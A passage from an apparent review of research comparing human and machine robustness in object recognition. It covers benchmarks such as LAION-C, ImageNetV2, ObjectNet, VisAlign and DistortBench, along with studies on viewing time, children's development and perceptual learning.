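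Some of the figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers may be mislabelled. Like people, every model in the main results except two versions of BEiT v2 did better on Geometric Shapes than on Stickers. Those two scored about 11% and 12% on Geometric Shapes but 35% and 44% on Stickers. The level-by-level results for ViT-H before fine-tuning show the same reversal. They average 12% on Geometric Shapes and 45% on Stickers, while the summary gives 64.4% and 24.6%. A labelling error wouldn't change the finding that the best models beat people on both distortions.

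### Do the best models match the best people?

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. This comparison can be misleading because a top score is partly luck, and a larger group has more chances to produce a high score by luck.

Here, though, chance inflates the best human scores more than the best model scores. Each vision model classified 21,840 images per distortion, so its accuracy has a standard error below 0.4 points. Each observer classified 300, which gives a standard error of up to about 3 points. If six observers had the same ability, the best would still score up to about 4 points above the average by chance. The best observers were 6 to 12 points above the average, so chance probably explains only part of their lead.

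The larger number of models is still an advantage, because models differ greatly in ability and the table can use a different one in each row. Using a single model throughout removes this advantage. EVA-02, another large vision transformer and the second-best model overall, beat the average observer on all six distortions, by 3 to 42 points. It also beat the best observers on four, but was about half a point behind them on Glitched and 4 points behind on Mosaic. The conclusion therefore holds reasonably well for these students, except possibly on Mosaic. Six people are too few to show how well the best human observers in general would do.

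The choice between the average and best observer matters only for the three distortions where scores are close. On Mosaic, for example, the best model scores 3 points above the average observer and 4 points below the best observer. On Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes, even the best observer scores at least 35 points below the best model.

The results also depend on the distortion levels. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, dropped to chance accuracy. Milder levels would shrink the gaps. Different levels could change whether people or models do better only if one group is better at weak levels and the other at strong ones.

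On Vertical Lines, EVA-02 had a higher average than people, but people beat every model at the strongest level. That lead is uncertain because it is based on the best observer, who saw only 60 images at that level. The fine-tuned ViT-H identified 90.0% of these images, so the models without this fine-tuning failed to use information that was still in the picture.

The choice of distortions has a larger effect on the averages. Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that current models handled easily, which worked against the models, but they also deliberately included images that people find difficult. A benchmark with more distortions like Mosaic and fewer like Luminance Checkerboard would give a much smaller machine advantage. The 20-point difference between EVA-G and the average observer applies to these six distortions and isn't an estimate of the difference on unfamiliar distortions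 in general.

### How models recognise covered objects

Li and colleagues suggest that, on the two distortions that cover the object, some vision transformers use bits of background that remain visible between the stickers. A patch of water, for example, makes a boat or a fish more likely than a chair. They infer this from the models' success on images that show almost nothing of the object, and haven't tested it directly. A direct test would remove the object from each photograph and measure how often models and people could still guess the category.

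*LAION-C* estimates that the Stickers distortion hid 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest, but these estimates are probably unreliable. The weakest level uses 100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which would cover only 51% of a 224-by-224 image even if none overlapped.

An answer based on the background still counts as correct, and people were free to use the background too, so this explanation doesn't invalidate the models' lead in accuracy. But if it is right, the lead might not hold when objects appear in unusual settings. A model that identifies a fish by the water around it might fail when the fish is on a kitchen table.

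Training may also have made covered objects more familiar to some models. EVA-G and EVA-02 learned by masked image modelling, in which the network predicts what is missing from an image with some patches hidden. Stickers and Geometric Shapes are new kinds of image, but they pose a similar problem. The two EVA models scored 53.4% and 40.6% on Stickers, while the three vision transformers trained by CLIP's method scored between 19% and 25%. Li and colleagues mention masked training as a possible reason. The BEiT v2 models had similar training and could have provided a second test, but their scores on these two distortions may be mislabelled.

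Irrelevant details misled GPT-4o on some images. Most of its wrong answers on Stickers images named something shown on the stickers. It also called a mosaic of a piece of fruit a butterfly, and gave the butterflies in the mosaic's small pictures as its reason.

### Newer multimodal models

The multimodal results come from 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, and no later multimodal model appears to have a published score on LAION-C. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the six distortions, but applies them to other image sets to study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the test images as it processes them.

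Scores for newer models would also be harder to interpret, because LAION-C's images and the code for making them are public and may have entered later training collections. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but a company that collects images automatically from the web could include it by accident.

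## Baselines from trained annotators and crowd workers

Other researchers have measured human accuracy outside the laboratory, usually without a time limit. This lets them use new, unaltered photographs, up to 1,000 categories, or hundreds of participants, but they give up the laboratory's control over viewing conditions. With unlimited time, people can also study a confusing picture and look up examples before they answer, which changes what the score means.

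### Five annotators and 1,000 categories

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) describe a year-long experiment in which five trained annotators took the full ImageNet test. The researchers first had to decide which answers to accept. ImageNet gives each image one label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a screen, which are ImageNet categories too. Some categories also overlap. For example, an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with visible tusks.

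Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a single answer matches the official label, would count "laptop" as wrong. Top-5 accuracy is too generous. ImageNet has five turtle categories, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of including the right one. Shankar and colleagues therefore used multi-label accuracy:

(1/n) · Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Lᵢ]

Here n is the number of images, aᵢ is the answer for image i, and Lᵢ is the set of acceptable labels for it. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise.

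To compile these sets, three of the annotators spent three months checking all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images. Such figures depend on who does the checking. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that crowd workers chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images. The workers had trouble telling some categories apart and accepted both labels for images of either, so some of the extra labels are probably mistakes.

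All five annotators then practised on 3,000 validation images with immediate feedback, and did extra drills on difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they could consult this guide and 100 example photographs per category, while the 2014 annotators had 13 per category.

The test had 2,000 images and took 28 days. Annotators spent a median of 26 seconds per image and 36 hours on the whole task, though a few images took up to 40 minutes. The human answers were then checked in the same way as the models' answers, with the two mixed together to reduce bias.

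The study's five annotators were all co-authors, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories. They were therefore unusually motivated. They also helped decide which labels counted as correct, so if they shared a mistaken idea about a dog breed, the labels could include the same mistake. Their memory of the test images is less of a concern. Three annotators had seen the images while compiling the labels and then waited about six months before being tested, but the two who had never seen them scored 95.7% and 97.3% on ImageNet, at least as well as most of the others.

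### New photographs for the same task

Half of the test images came from ImageNetV2, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built by closely following ImageNet's original collection process (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models' top-1 accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original test set. The drop was smaller for models that did better on the original set, which is the opposite of what should happen if the drop came from researchers tuning their models to that set over many years.

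The new photographs might also just be harder, in which case people should lose accuracy too. Shankar and colleagues' annotators lost almost none.

| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
| Annotator A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Annotator B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
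| Annotator C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Annotator D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Annotator E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |

AdvProp and FixRes are large CNNs, and FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram images. With 1,000 images from each set, an annotator's change in accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. The annotators may therefore have lost a little accuracy, but clearly less than the models did. The annotators saw the two sets shuffled together, so they couldn't have tried harder on one of them.

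Counting only one label per image as correct explains part of the models' original drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2. This fits Shankar and colleagues' finding that the drop shrank to between 5 and 8 points when any valid label counted. Wrong official labels, which Volkov and colleagues suspected in ImageNetV2, can't easily explain the remaining drop, because the annotators judged each answer directly.

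With unlimited time, people can spend longer on a hard image instead of getting it wrong, so their accuracy could hide some extra difficulty. This may have happened with ImageNetV2, since the annotators' median time was a minute or less for 756 of the ImageNet images but only 714 of the ImageNetV2 images. The difference is small and may be partly chance. A test with a fixed viewing time would show whether people's accuracy holds up as well when they can't take longer on hard images.

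The human lead depends heavily on what the photograph shows. On the 590 inanimate-object categories, FixRes scored 95.0% on ImageNet and 89.1% on ImageNetV2. Annotator A, the least accurate of the five overall, scored 97.0% and 96.7%, and annotator C scored 99.1% and 99.8%. All five annotators missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. An overall score therefore combines humans' clear advantage on objects with their weakness in naming animals, especially dogs.

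The results also cast doubt on the 2015 claim of superhuman accuracy. The annotators were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015. By 2020 the best models roughly matched the annotators on ImageNet, but even annotator A was more accurate than those models on ImageNetV2.

### ObjectNet and its human figure

ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from ImageNet, but *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), differs much more. Crowd workers photographed household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so models can rely much less on typical settings and angles. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On those 113, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

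Researchers often compare these scores with a human accuracy of about 95%. According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), this figure comes from a pilot study in which people named the objects in each scene. That task is easier than the models' because a person who lists a chair, a towel and a hammer gets credit if the label is "hammer", whereas a model's top-1 score depends on one answer.

Borji also objected that the models had to find the right object in a cluttered scene before they could recognise it. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and tested six CNNs on the cropped pictures. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole scenes. For AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, which Barbu and colleagues had also tested, the cropped results were about 10 to 15 points higher than the published ones. This second gain is smaller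 because Borji's models scored below the published results on whole scenes, perhaps because he didn't average over several altered copies of each image.

Cropping makes an object larger and removes distractions, but it also shows the model where the object is, which people in the pilot study had to work out themselves. Testing on uncropped images is therefore closer to the task that people did, while cropping comes closer to isolating recognition. Borji estimated that even a gain of 30 points over the best published result would leave models at least 15 points below their ImageNet accuracy.

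In a longer analysis, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) wrote that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people. His examples include objects hidden by a hand, objects in dim light, and a few wrong labels. His claim is hard to reconcile with 95% human accuracy, but he based it on his own inspection of the images and didn't measure how often people failed.

### Typing a name or choosing from a list

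Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, tested people on parts of ObjectNet in three experiments. Most participants saw each image only briefly, but one group of 25 could look for as long as they liked before typing one word for the object that stood out. Another 25 did the same task after seeing each image for 50 milliseconds. The models had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the most accurate was CoCa, which was trained on captioned web images.

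| Naming accuracy | Cropped object | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 96% | 94% |
| People, 50 ms | 83% | 71% |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% |

The 94% does little to confirm the 95% from the pilot study, because Kul and Wills had kept only images that eight volunteers all named correctly. A later group was almost certain to do well on them. The selection doesn't favour models in the same way, so the 24-point gap on whole scenes probably overstates the gap on ObjectNet as a whole.

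Kul and Wills conclude that background clutter harms people less than it harms models, but this depends on how long people see the image. People with unlimited time lost 2 points on whole scenes, compared with 5 for CoCa and 12 for people who saw the image for 50 milliseconds.

The form of the answer matters even more. In another experiment, 398 people viewed images from the same set online for 50 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories. They averaged 86%, compared with 71% for the people who had typed a name. CoCa's score rose from 70% to 92% when it chose among the same nine categories. So people and CoCa were about level when the answer was open or came from a long list, but CoCa was 6 points ahead when the list was short.

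Kul and Wills could only ask the online participants to find a quiet room. When people repeated the test after a five-minute break, 111 of the 398 fell short of what the study counts as substantial agreement with their own earlier answers. Some of them may have found the images hard to see at that speed, and others may have stopped paying attention, but the data don't distinguish between these causes.

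These results are the best recent evidence here on how newer models perform on ObjectNet's photographs, but they cover only a few categories. Kul and Wills chose some categories that CNNs classified well and some that they classified very poorly, such as plates, vases and baskets. The CNNs' poor results on plates therefore partly reflect how the categories were chosen. CoCa came from software available in June 2024, so the results don't cover multimodal models released since.

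### When a model should decline to answer

Human baselines can also set a standard for a system to meet. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) turned the range of distortion that people tolerate into a reliability requirement. If people still recognise a pedestrian in moderate fog, for example, a vision system should too. Careless participants would make the tolerated range look narrower, which would loosen the requirement and could let a weak model pass.

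People also sometimes say that they can't tell what a picture shows. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models do this on the same images as people. Its test set has 900 images and ten categories, nine animals plus humans. A model should classify the images that clearly show one of the ten and abstain on those that show something else, such as a truck or a donkey. The remaining 200 images are cropped or distorted, and the right response to them is uncertain.

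For each uncertain image, 134 crowd workers chose one of the ten categories or an option for "none, uncertain or unrecognizable". Lee and colleagues used 134 workers to keep the error within 5%, although the usual 95% margin is closer to 8 points when people are evenly split. This is still far more answers per image than any laboratory study in this field has collected, and it shows how people disagree about a single image.

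The quality check may have made the workers look more cautious than most people. Each worker also saw ten images that contained none of the categories, and Lee and colleagues discarded the results of anyone who named an animal in them. This removed careless workers but also attentive ones who tend to guess. The forced choice used in laboratory experiments avoids this problem but can't show when people would rather not answer.

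To compare a model's probabilities q with the workers' shares p over the 11 possible responses, Lee and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, whose standard form is

h = √[ ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Lee and colleagues preferred it partly because they expected it to reflect how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers. It does so when people disagree, but when they all give the same answer, the formula reduces to √(1 − √q), where q is the model's probability for that answer, and the spread over the other answers has no effect.

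Lee and colleagues combined five network designs with several methods of abstaining. Methods that did well on clear images often failed to abstain when they should. With one method, a CNN called DenseNet had a distance of 0.079 on ordinary animal photographs but 0.997 on pictures of unrelated things, which means it almost never abstained on the unrelated pictures. Another method lowered the distance on unrelated pictures to 0.612 but raised it on animal photographs to 0.272. On the uncertain images, no combination got below 0.543, which is about the distance of a model that gives only 50% to an answer everyone agrees on.

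Lee and colleagues also calculated a reliability score, which gives 1 point for the right response and subtracts c points for a harmful wrong answer. Abstaining on a recognisable image earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so on such an image a model should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 450, that requires more than 99.7% confidence. The best combination scored 526 with no penalty for errors and −115,124 at c = 450, which implies 257 harmful errors on 900 images. All the models were trained on roughly 1,100 photographs per category, so models trained on web-scale data might do much better.

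### What three annotators can settle

A small human sample can make a comparison inconclusive even when researchers test the models thoroughly. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 13,500 distorted photographs. The models had to identify the distortion and its strength from four options, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". Identifying a distortion is a different task from recognising the object, so the results don't measure the robustness gap.

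The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions, and their majority vote scored 65.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the human score is 59.4% to 71.5%, which includes the model's score, so Goyal and colleagues describe the human lead as indicative but not conclusive.

The human lead is weaker than the interval suggests, because the 65.7% excludes 23 images on which the three annotators had no majority. These were probably among the hardest, and the model was scored on questions of that kind too. The majority was right on about 153 of the other 233 images. Counting the 23 as errors gives 153 out of 256, or 59.8%, which is below the model's score. A random choice among the three conflicting answers would be right at most a third of the time, which would raise human accuracy to 62.8% at best. So on all 256 images, the human lead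 is at most about one point and may not exist.

It is also unusual to compare a vote among three people with a single model. Individually, the annotators averaged 60.2%, slightly less than Qwen3.5 27B. The fairest comparison would use the model's answers to the same 256 questions and either compare one person with one model or use votes for both.

To estimate human accuracy to within two points, Goyal and colleagues would need about 2,200 images with a majority answer, over nine times the 233 they had. Their results for single distortions are even less certain, since those images cover 27 distortions, an average of fewer than nine each. For example, people scored 83.3% at identifying the marks left by noise removal, while the models averaged 26.2%. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but a few different answers would change the human figure considerably.

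## How viewing time, age and practice change the human score

Testing more people makes a human baseline more precise, but it still applies only to that experiment's conditions. The same people may score much higher if they see each picture for longer or have practised on similar pictures, and children may score differently from adults. Some of these effects are as large as the gaps between people and models.

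### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied how long people could look at an object turned to an odd angle. They made pictures from 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, showing each one upright and rotated, with no background. Half of the 24 observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A mask of flickering coloured noise followed, and the observers then chose between two names for the object. All 24 later saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

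The researchers gave the same two-way choice to five vision networks and seven models that handle both images and text.

| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (mean) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
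| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

On rotated objects, people were 32 points ahead of the vision networks with unlimited viewing time, 21 points ahead at 150 milliseconds and only 3 points ahead at 40 milliseconds. The robustness gap therefore depends heavily on how long people can look. The networks still scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees, so their errors came from the rotation rather than the artificial look of the pictures.

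The two-way choice hides part of the effect. If an observer recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

By this formula, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds. The formula assumes that wrong guesses are random, which isn't always true here. Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must sometimes have favoured the wrong name.

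The wrong names came from Noisy Student, the most accurate of the 52 models in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. Ollikka and colleagues also used it to choose the rotated pictures, taking 51 that it had recognised and 45 that it had not. This selection lowers other networks' scores, because networks tend to fail on the same pictures. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that Noisy Student had recognised and 54.2% on the others. In an earlier study, Noisy Student had failed on only 14.5% of random poses. If its failures had made up that share of the rotated pictures, the five networks would have averaged about 76%, and their gap to people with unlimited time would have been about 23 points instead of 32.

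Besides having more time, observers in the unlimited condition had already seen the pictures once, saw no mask, and had the two names on the screen from the start. Someone who knows that the answer is either "stretcher" or "matchstick" can check the picture for each. Ollikka and colleagues expect the first viewing to have had a negligible effect, but they didn't test the effect of showing the names early. These differences don't affect the rise in score between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because both groups did the same task.

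The Gemini models were almost as accurate as people with unlimited time. They may have been trained on more rotated objects than the other models, or even on the objects used in this test, since the 3D files were available online. All of the multimodal models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table can't show how well current ones recognize objects in unusual poses.

### How long a photograph needs

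*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) used viewing time to measure how difficult an image is. The researchers took 5,000 photographs of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, and cropped them around the object. Online workers saw each photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and then chose the object's name from a list of 50. After the researchers removed faulty images, 4,771 photographs remained, with seven answers per photograph at each viewing time, or 200,382 in total.

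The minimum viewing time of an image x is the shortest time at which most people recognise it:

MVT(x) = the smallest t for which p(x, t) > ½

where p(x, t) is the share of people who name the object correctly after seeing it for time t. With seven people, at least four must be right. This makes the value for a single photograph quite unreliable. If 60% of all people can recognise an image at some viewing time, a random group of seven will still fail to produce four correct answers about 29% of the time. Averages over many photographs are more trustworthy.

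Most of the photographs were easy, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of the score on such datasets comes from images that people recognise quickly. The harder photographs tended to show partly hidden objects, poor lighting or atypical examples of a category. Most models were much less accurate on these, but people in the laboratory were still nearly perfect when they had 10 seconds.

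The finding about people follows partly from the definition. An image counts as needing 10 seconds only if most people recognise it at 10 seconds, so images that nobody could recognise can't lower the human score. The laboratory test is a better check because it used different people, but it had only 12 observers and 200 photographs. It produced about 400 answers at 10 seconds, probably only a few dozen of them for the hardest images.

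ImageNet and ObjectNet had very similar distributions of difficulty for people, even though models do much worse on ObjectNet. This is evidence against the idea that ObjectNet's photographs are simply harder to recognise. It doesn't fully answer Borji's objection that people find many of them hard, because cropping removed the clutter he considered part of the problem.

Equipment also affects the score. At 17 milliseconds, people tested in the laboratory were half as accurate as people tested online at home. Mayo and colleagues think this is because many home monitors fade slowly and leave the picture visible for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds, people in the laboratory scored about 10 points higher, probably because they were less distracted. An online baseline can therefore be too high at very short viewing times and too low at long ones.

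### Reading a baseline taken at 200 milliseconds

People saw the images in the 17 datasets for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what people can recognise. More viewing time would probably widen their lead where they already did better, as on sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, and might put them ahead where a model scored slightly higher.

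Ollikka and colleagues found a large human lead, whereas the 2021 study found that the best models had overtaken people on most distortions. Ollikka and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, rotating an object changes the overall structure of the image, while many of the earlier distortions mainly affect its texture. Second, the earlier observers had little time to view each image. The newer results suggest that the kind of image matters more, because people were still 21 points ahead of the vision networks at 150 milliseconds, a shorter view than in the 2021 study.

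Even with enough time for several eye movements, observers in the LAION-C study scored far below the best vision models on some distortions. It is hard to predict how much people would gain from extra time on the 17 datasets, because Mayo and colleagues measured viewing times for undistorted photographs. A noisy or blurred photograph may take longer to recognize, or it may contain too little information however long people look.

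### Which comparison is fair?

Researchers limit viewing time to compare feedforward networks with a similar process in the brain. The opposing argument is that people normally look for as long as they need, so a model that outperforms them only when they get a brief look hasn't reached human-level vision.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a paper on comparing human and machine perception, distinguishes comparisons that set a benchmark for human-level performance from those meant to identify which features of perception people and machines share. Brief viewing makes sense for studying a shared mechanism. For a benchmark, the viewing time should match the intended use. Someone sorting photographs can study each one, but a driver may have to recognise a pedestrian in a fraction of a second.

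A 200-millisecond viewing time is a compromise even as a way to match the mechanisms of human and machine vision. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that visual processing is mainly feedforward for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that feedback begins after that. If so, a 200-millisecond view leaves time for some feedback before the mask appears. In theory, a 40-millisecond view is a better match, but it may also stop people from taking in fine detail, which a network receives in full. The case for limiting people's viewing time is weaker still when the comparison is with multimodal models that can use the possible answers while processing the image.

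Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, point out that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network without memory of earlier inputs. They recommend choosing it according to the behaviour under study and taking it into account when interpreting the scores. Their other advice is to:

- isolate the property that is supposed to explain a difference
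- distinguish a mechanism that is enough to solve a task from one that is necessary for it
- test whether a result holds for other tasks and images
- avoid assuming that a machine solves a problem as people would

Firestone (2020) distinguishes performance, which is what a system scores on a particular test, from competence, which is what it is able to do. People and machines differ in traits such as memory capacity, so they may perform differently even when their abilities are similar. The pose experiment shows this even among humans, who scored 69.8% or 98.9% on rotated objects depending on the test. Model scores should be interpreted with the same caution. CLIP's accuracy, for example, depends heavily on how the user words the categories.

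A high score can mislead as well. In one of Funke and colleagues' experiments, people and a ResNet-50 had to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among other lines. The network, fine-tuned for this task, scored 99.95%, and people scored 88.4%. But when the researchers changed the lines from black to white, people scored 90.5% and the network scored close to chance.

A second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels still got close to 90% right. It apparently relied on a flaw in the images. A short line with a loose end usually meant the outline was open, because all the surrounding lines were longer. The ResNet-50 didn't seem to depend on this shortcut, but the result shows that a network can score well on this task without following an outline all the way round. In another experiment, a reported difference between human and machine object recognition disappeared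 when Funke and colleagues made the test conditions more equal.

These examples support testing people at several viewing times, including an unlimited one, and reporting all the scores. Researchers who test only one viewing time can't tell whether a human error comes from lack of time or from lack of information in the image.

### Children's robustness

The best models of 2021 had learned from far more images than earlier ones, and people might also be robust because they have seen so much. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children and teenagers aged 4 to 15 and nine adults.

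A version of the Tübingen protocol adapted for children showed each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The child then pointed to one of 16 pictures on a printed sheet, with no time limit. Children played the part of a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, collected coins and stars, and could stop after any block of 20 images. To avoid frustrating them, the experiment used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

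Forty-eight children saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels black or white. Another 46 saw images with eidolon warping at four strengths, including zero. The remaining 52 saw cue-conflict images. Even the youngest in this group chose the shape in 88% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Three adults took part in each experiment.

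Children aged 4 to 6 recognised fewer objects than older children and adults, even without distortion, but the gap varied greatly between categories. They recognised airplanes almost as well as adults did, but scored 36% on clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Many young children may not know clocks well, or may not know the type shown, so their low score is weak evidence of how well they recognise objects in noisy images.

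Huber and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy relative to each group's own starting point:

relative accuracy at level s = accuracy at level s ÷ accuracy without distortion

On this measure, the youngest children's accuracy fell about as steeply as adults' under noise, and only slightly more steeply under eidolon warping. Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is largely in place by the age of five. They acknowledge that the measure can make a poor observer look robust, because someone who guesses on every image keeps 100% of their original accuracy. But the children weren't guessing, and even the youngest had higher absolute accuracy on distorted images than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, the two tested models trained only on ImageNet.

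The comparison between children and adults would be more precise with more than three adults per experiment. Choosing photographs that adults had recognised favours people over models, and may also have favoured adults over children.

### How many images has a child seen?

To compare children's experience with a model's training, Huber and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. They estimated 2.56 fixations per waking second for children aged 4 to 6 and 3.42 for adults. Much of what a person sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, so they also tried counting one new image per second, per eight seconds and per minute. Applied to a five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day, the four rules give roughly these totals:

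| Rule for counting a new image | Images by age five |
|---|---|
| Every fixation | 202 million |
| Every second | 79 million |
| Every eight seconds | 10 million |
| Every minute | 1.3 million |

The images a model sees are also hard to count, because models usually go through their training set several times. A network that goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images 90 times processes about 115 million images, which is within the range of the two highest estimates for a child. Yet Huber and colleagues found that the ImageNet-trained models were 15% to 30% less robust than children aged 4 to 6.

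SWAG, a CNN trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, was the closest match for teenagers aged 13 to 15. Both averaged about 65% on moderately and strongly distorted images. SWAG had processed 7.2 billion images, counting repeats, while the teenagers had made an estimated 779 million fixations. SWAG was also the best of the five vision networks in the pose experiment, but it scored only 70.1% on rotated objects, so it was less robust than humans there despite its huge training set.

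BiT-M is an exception to the pattern. It learned from 14 million images and was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who has seen about 13 million, counting one every eight seconds. (Huber and colleagues say this match uses one image per second, but that would give about 100 million.) The totals no longer match if one also counts BiT-M's repeated passes through its images. Whether people learn from fewer images than BiT-M therefore depends on how the images are counted.

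The results make it unlikely that people need billions of different images to become robust, but they don't show that robustness is innate or that experience matters little. By the age of four, children have spent years watching objects move, turn and pass behind other things, and have often handled the same objects. Seeing one cup from many angles may teach a child more about recognising cups than seeing many unrelated photographs. Children may also have seen objects in poor visibility many times, such as in rain or dim light.

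Huber and colleagues discuss these differences in the quality of experience and two other possible explanations. Evolution may have given people useful assumptions about how objects behave, and the brain may create extra training material by recombining memories during sleep. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't include infants, who would have had much less time to learn.

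More lifelike data alone has not closed the gap with humans for the networks tested so far. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that self-supervised networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human object recognition. But that estimate extrapolates from particular learning methods, and a better method could need much less experience.

### Practice with noisy images

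Adults can still become more robust to noise with a few hours of practice. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025), 20 people trained on 800 noisy photographs in 16 categories over four sessions of about an hour each. Each photograph emerged gradually from noise until the observer stopped it and named the object. Observers then marked the parts of the image that had helped them and learned whether they were right.

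Before and after training, the researchers showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and estimated how much signal each person needed to classify 57% of the images correctly. Signal was the photograph's share of the noisy image, the same measure Jang and colleagues used in 2021. After training, people needed significantly less signal even though all the test photographs were new to them, so what they had learned applied beyond the practice pictures.

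Six CNNs trained on the same 800 images improved much more, because they started far behind. After training, they handled noise significantly better than people had before practice, but did not differ significantly from people after practice. In 2021, Jang and colleagues' noise-trained network beat every observer, but none of those observers had received comparable training, so some of the network's lead may have come from practice. The newer networks trained on only 800 noisy images, however, so a network with more training might still outperform people who have practised.

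A second experiment tested what people had learned. Sixteen people practised on 400 noisy pictures of animals, and another 16 on 400 of objects such as sofas and teapots. Everyone in the animal group got better at recognising animals, but the group didn't improve significantly on objects. In the object group, 13 of 16 people improved on objects, but the group didn't improve significantly on animals. This makes it unlikely that people had merely become used to the task or learned to ignore the noise. The evidence is weaker for the object group, because its improvement on objects wasn't quite significantly greater than its improvement on animals.

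Ordinary networks, unlike people, improved on both the trained and the untrained categories. Jang and Tong then trained networks with moderate noise until the networks were about as robust as people before practice. Further training with strong noise now helped mainly with the trained categories, as practice had for people. Jang and Tong see this as support for the idea that people acquire general robustness from everyday encounters with rain, snow and fog, and later learn how particular objects look in noise.

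The similarity fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. If people were born with a good noise filter, there would also be little room for general improvement, and practice would help mainly with particular categories. The experiment shows that adults can learn to recognise certain objects in stronger noise, but it doesn't show how they became so robust. It is also compatible with the results from children, since learning from a few hundred examples is very different from needing billions.

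Practice could also affect ordinary laboratory baselines. In the Tübingen experiments, observers saw the same 16 categories throughout a session, which might have helped them learn how those categories look when distorted. Unlike Jang and Tong's observers, they got no feedback on individual distorted images, so any improvement was probably smaller. Comparing accuracy early and late in each session would show whether they improved.

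## How to measure whether people and models fail on the same images

Most of the comparisons so far measure how many images people and models get right. But a person and a model with equal accuracy may fail on different images.

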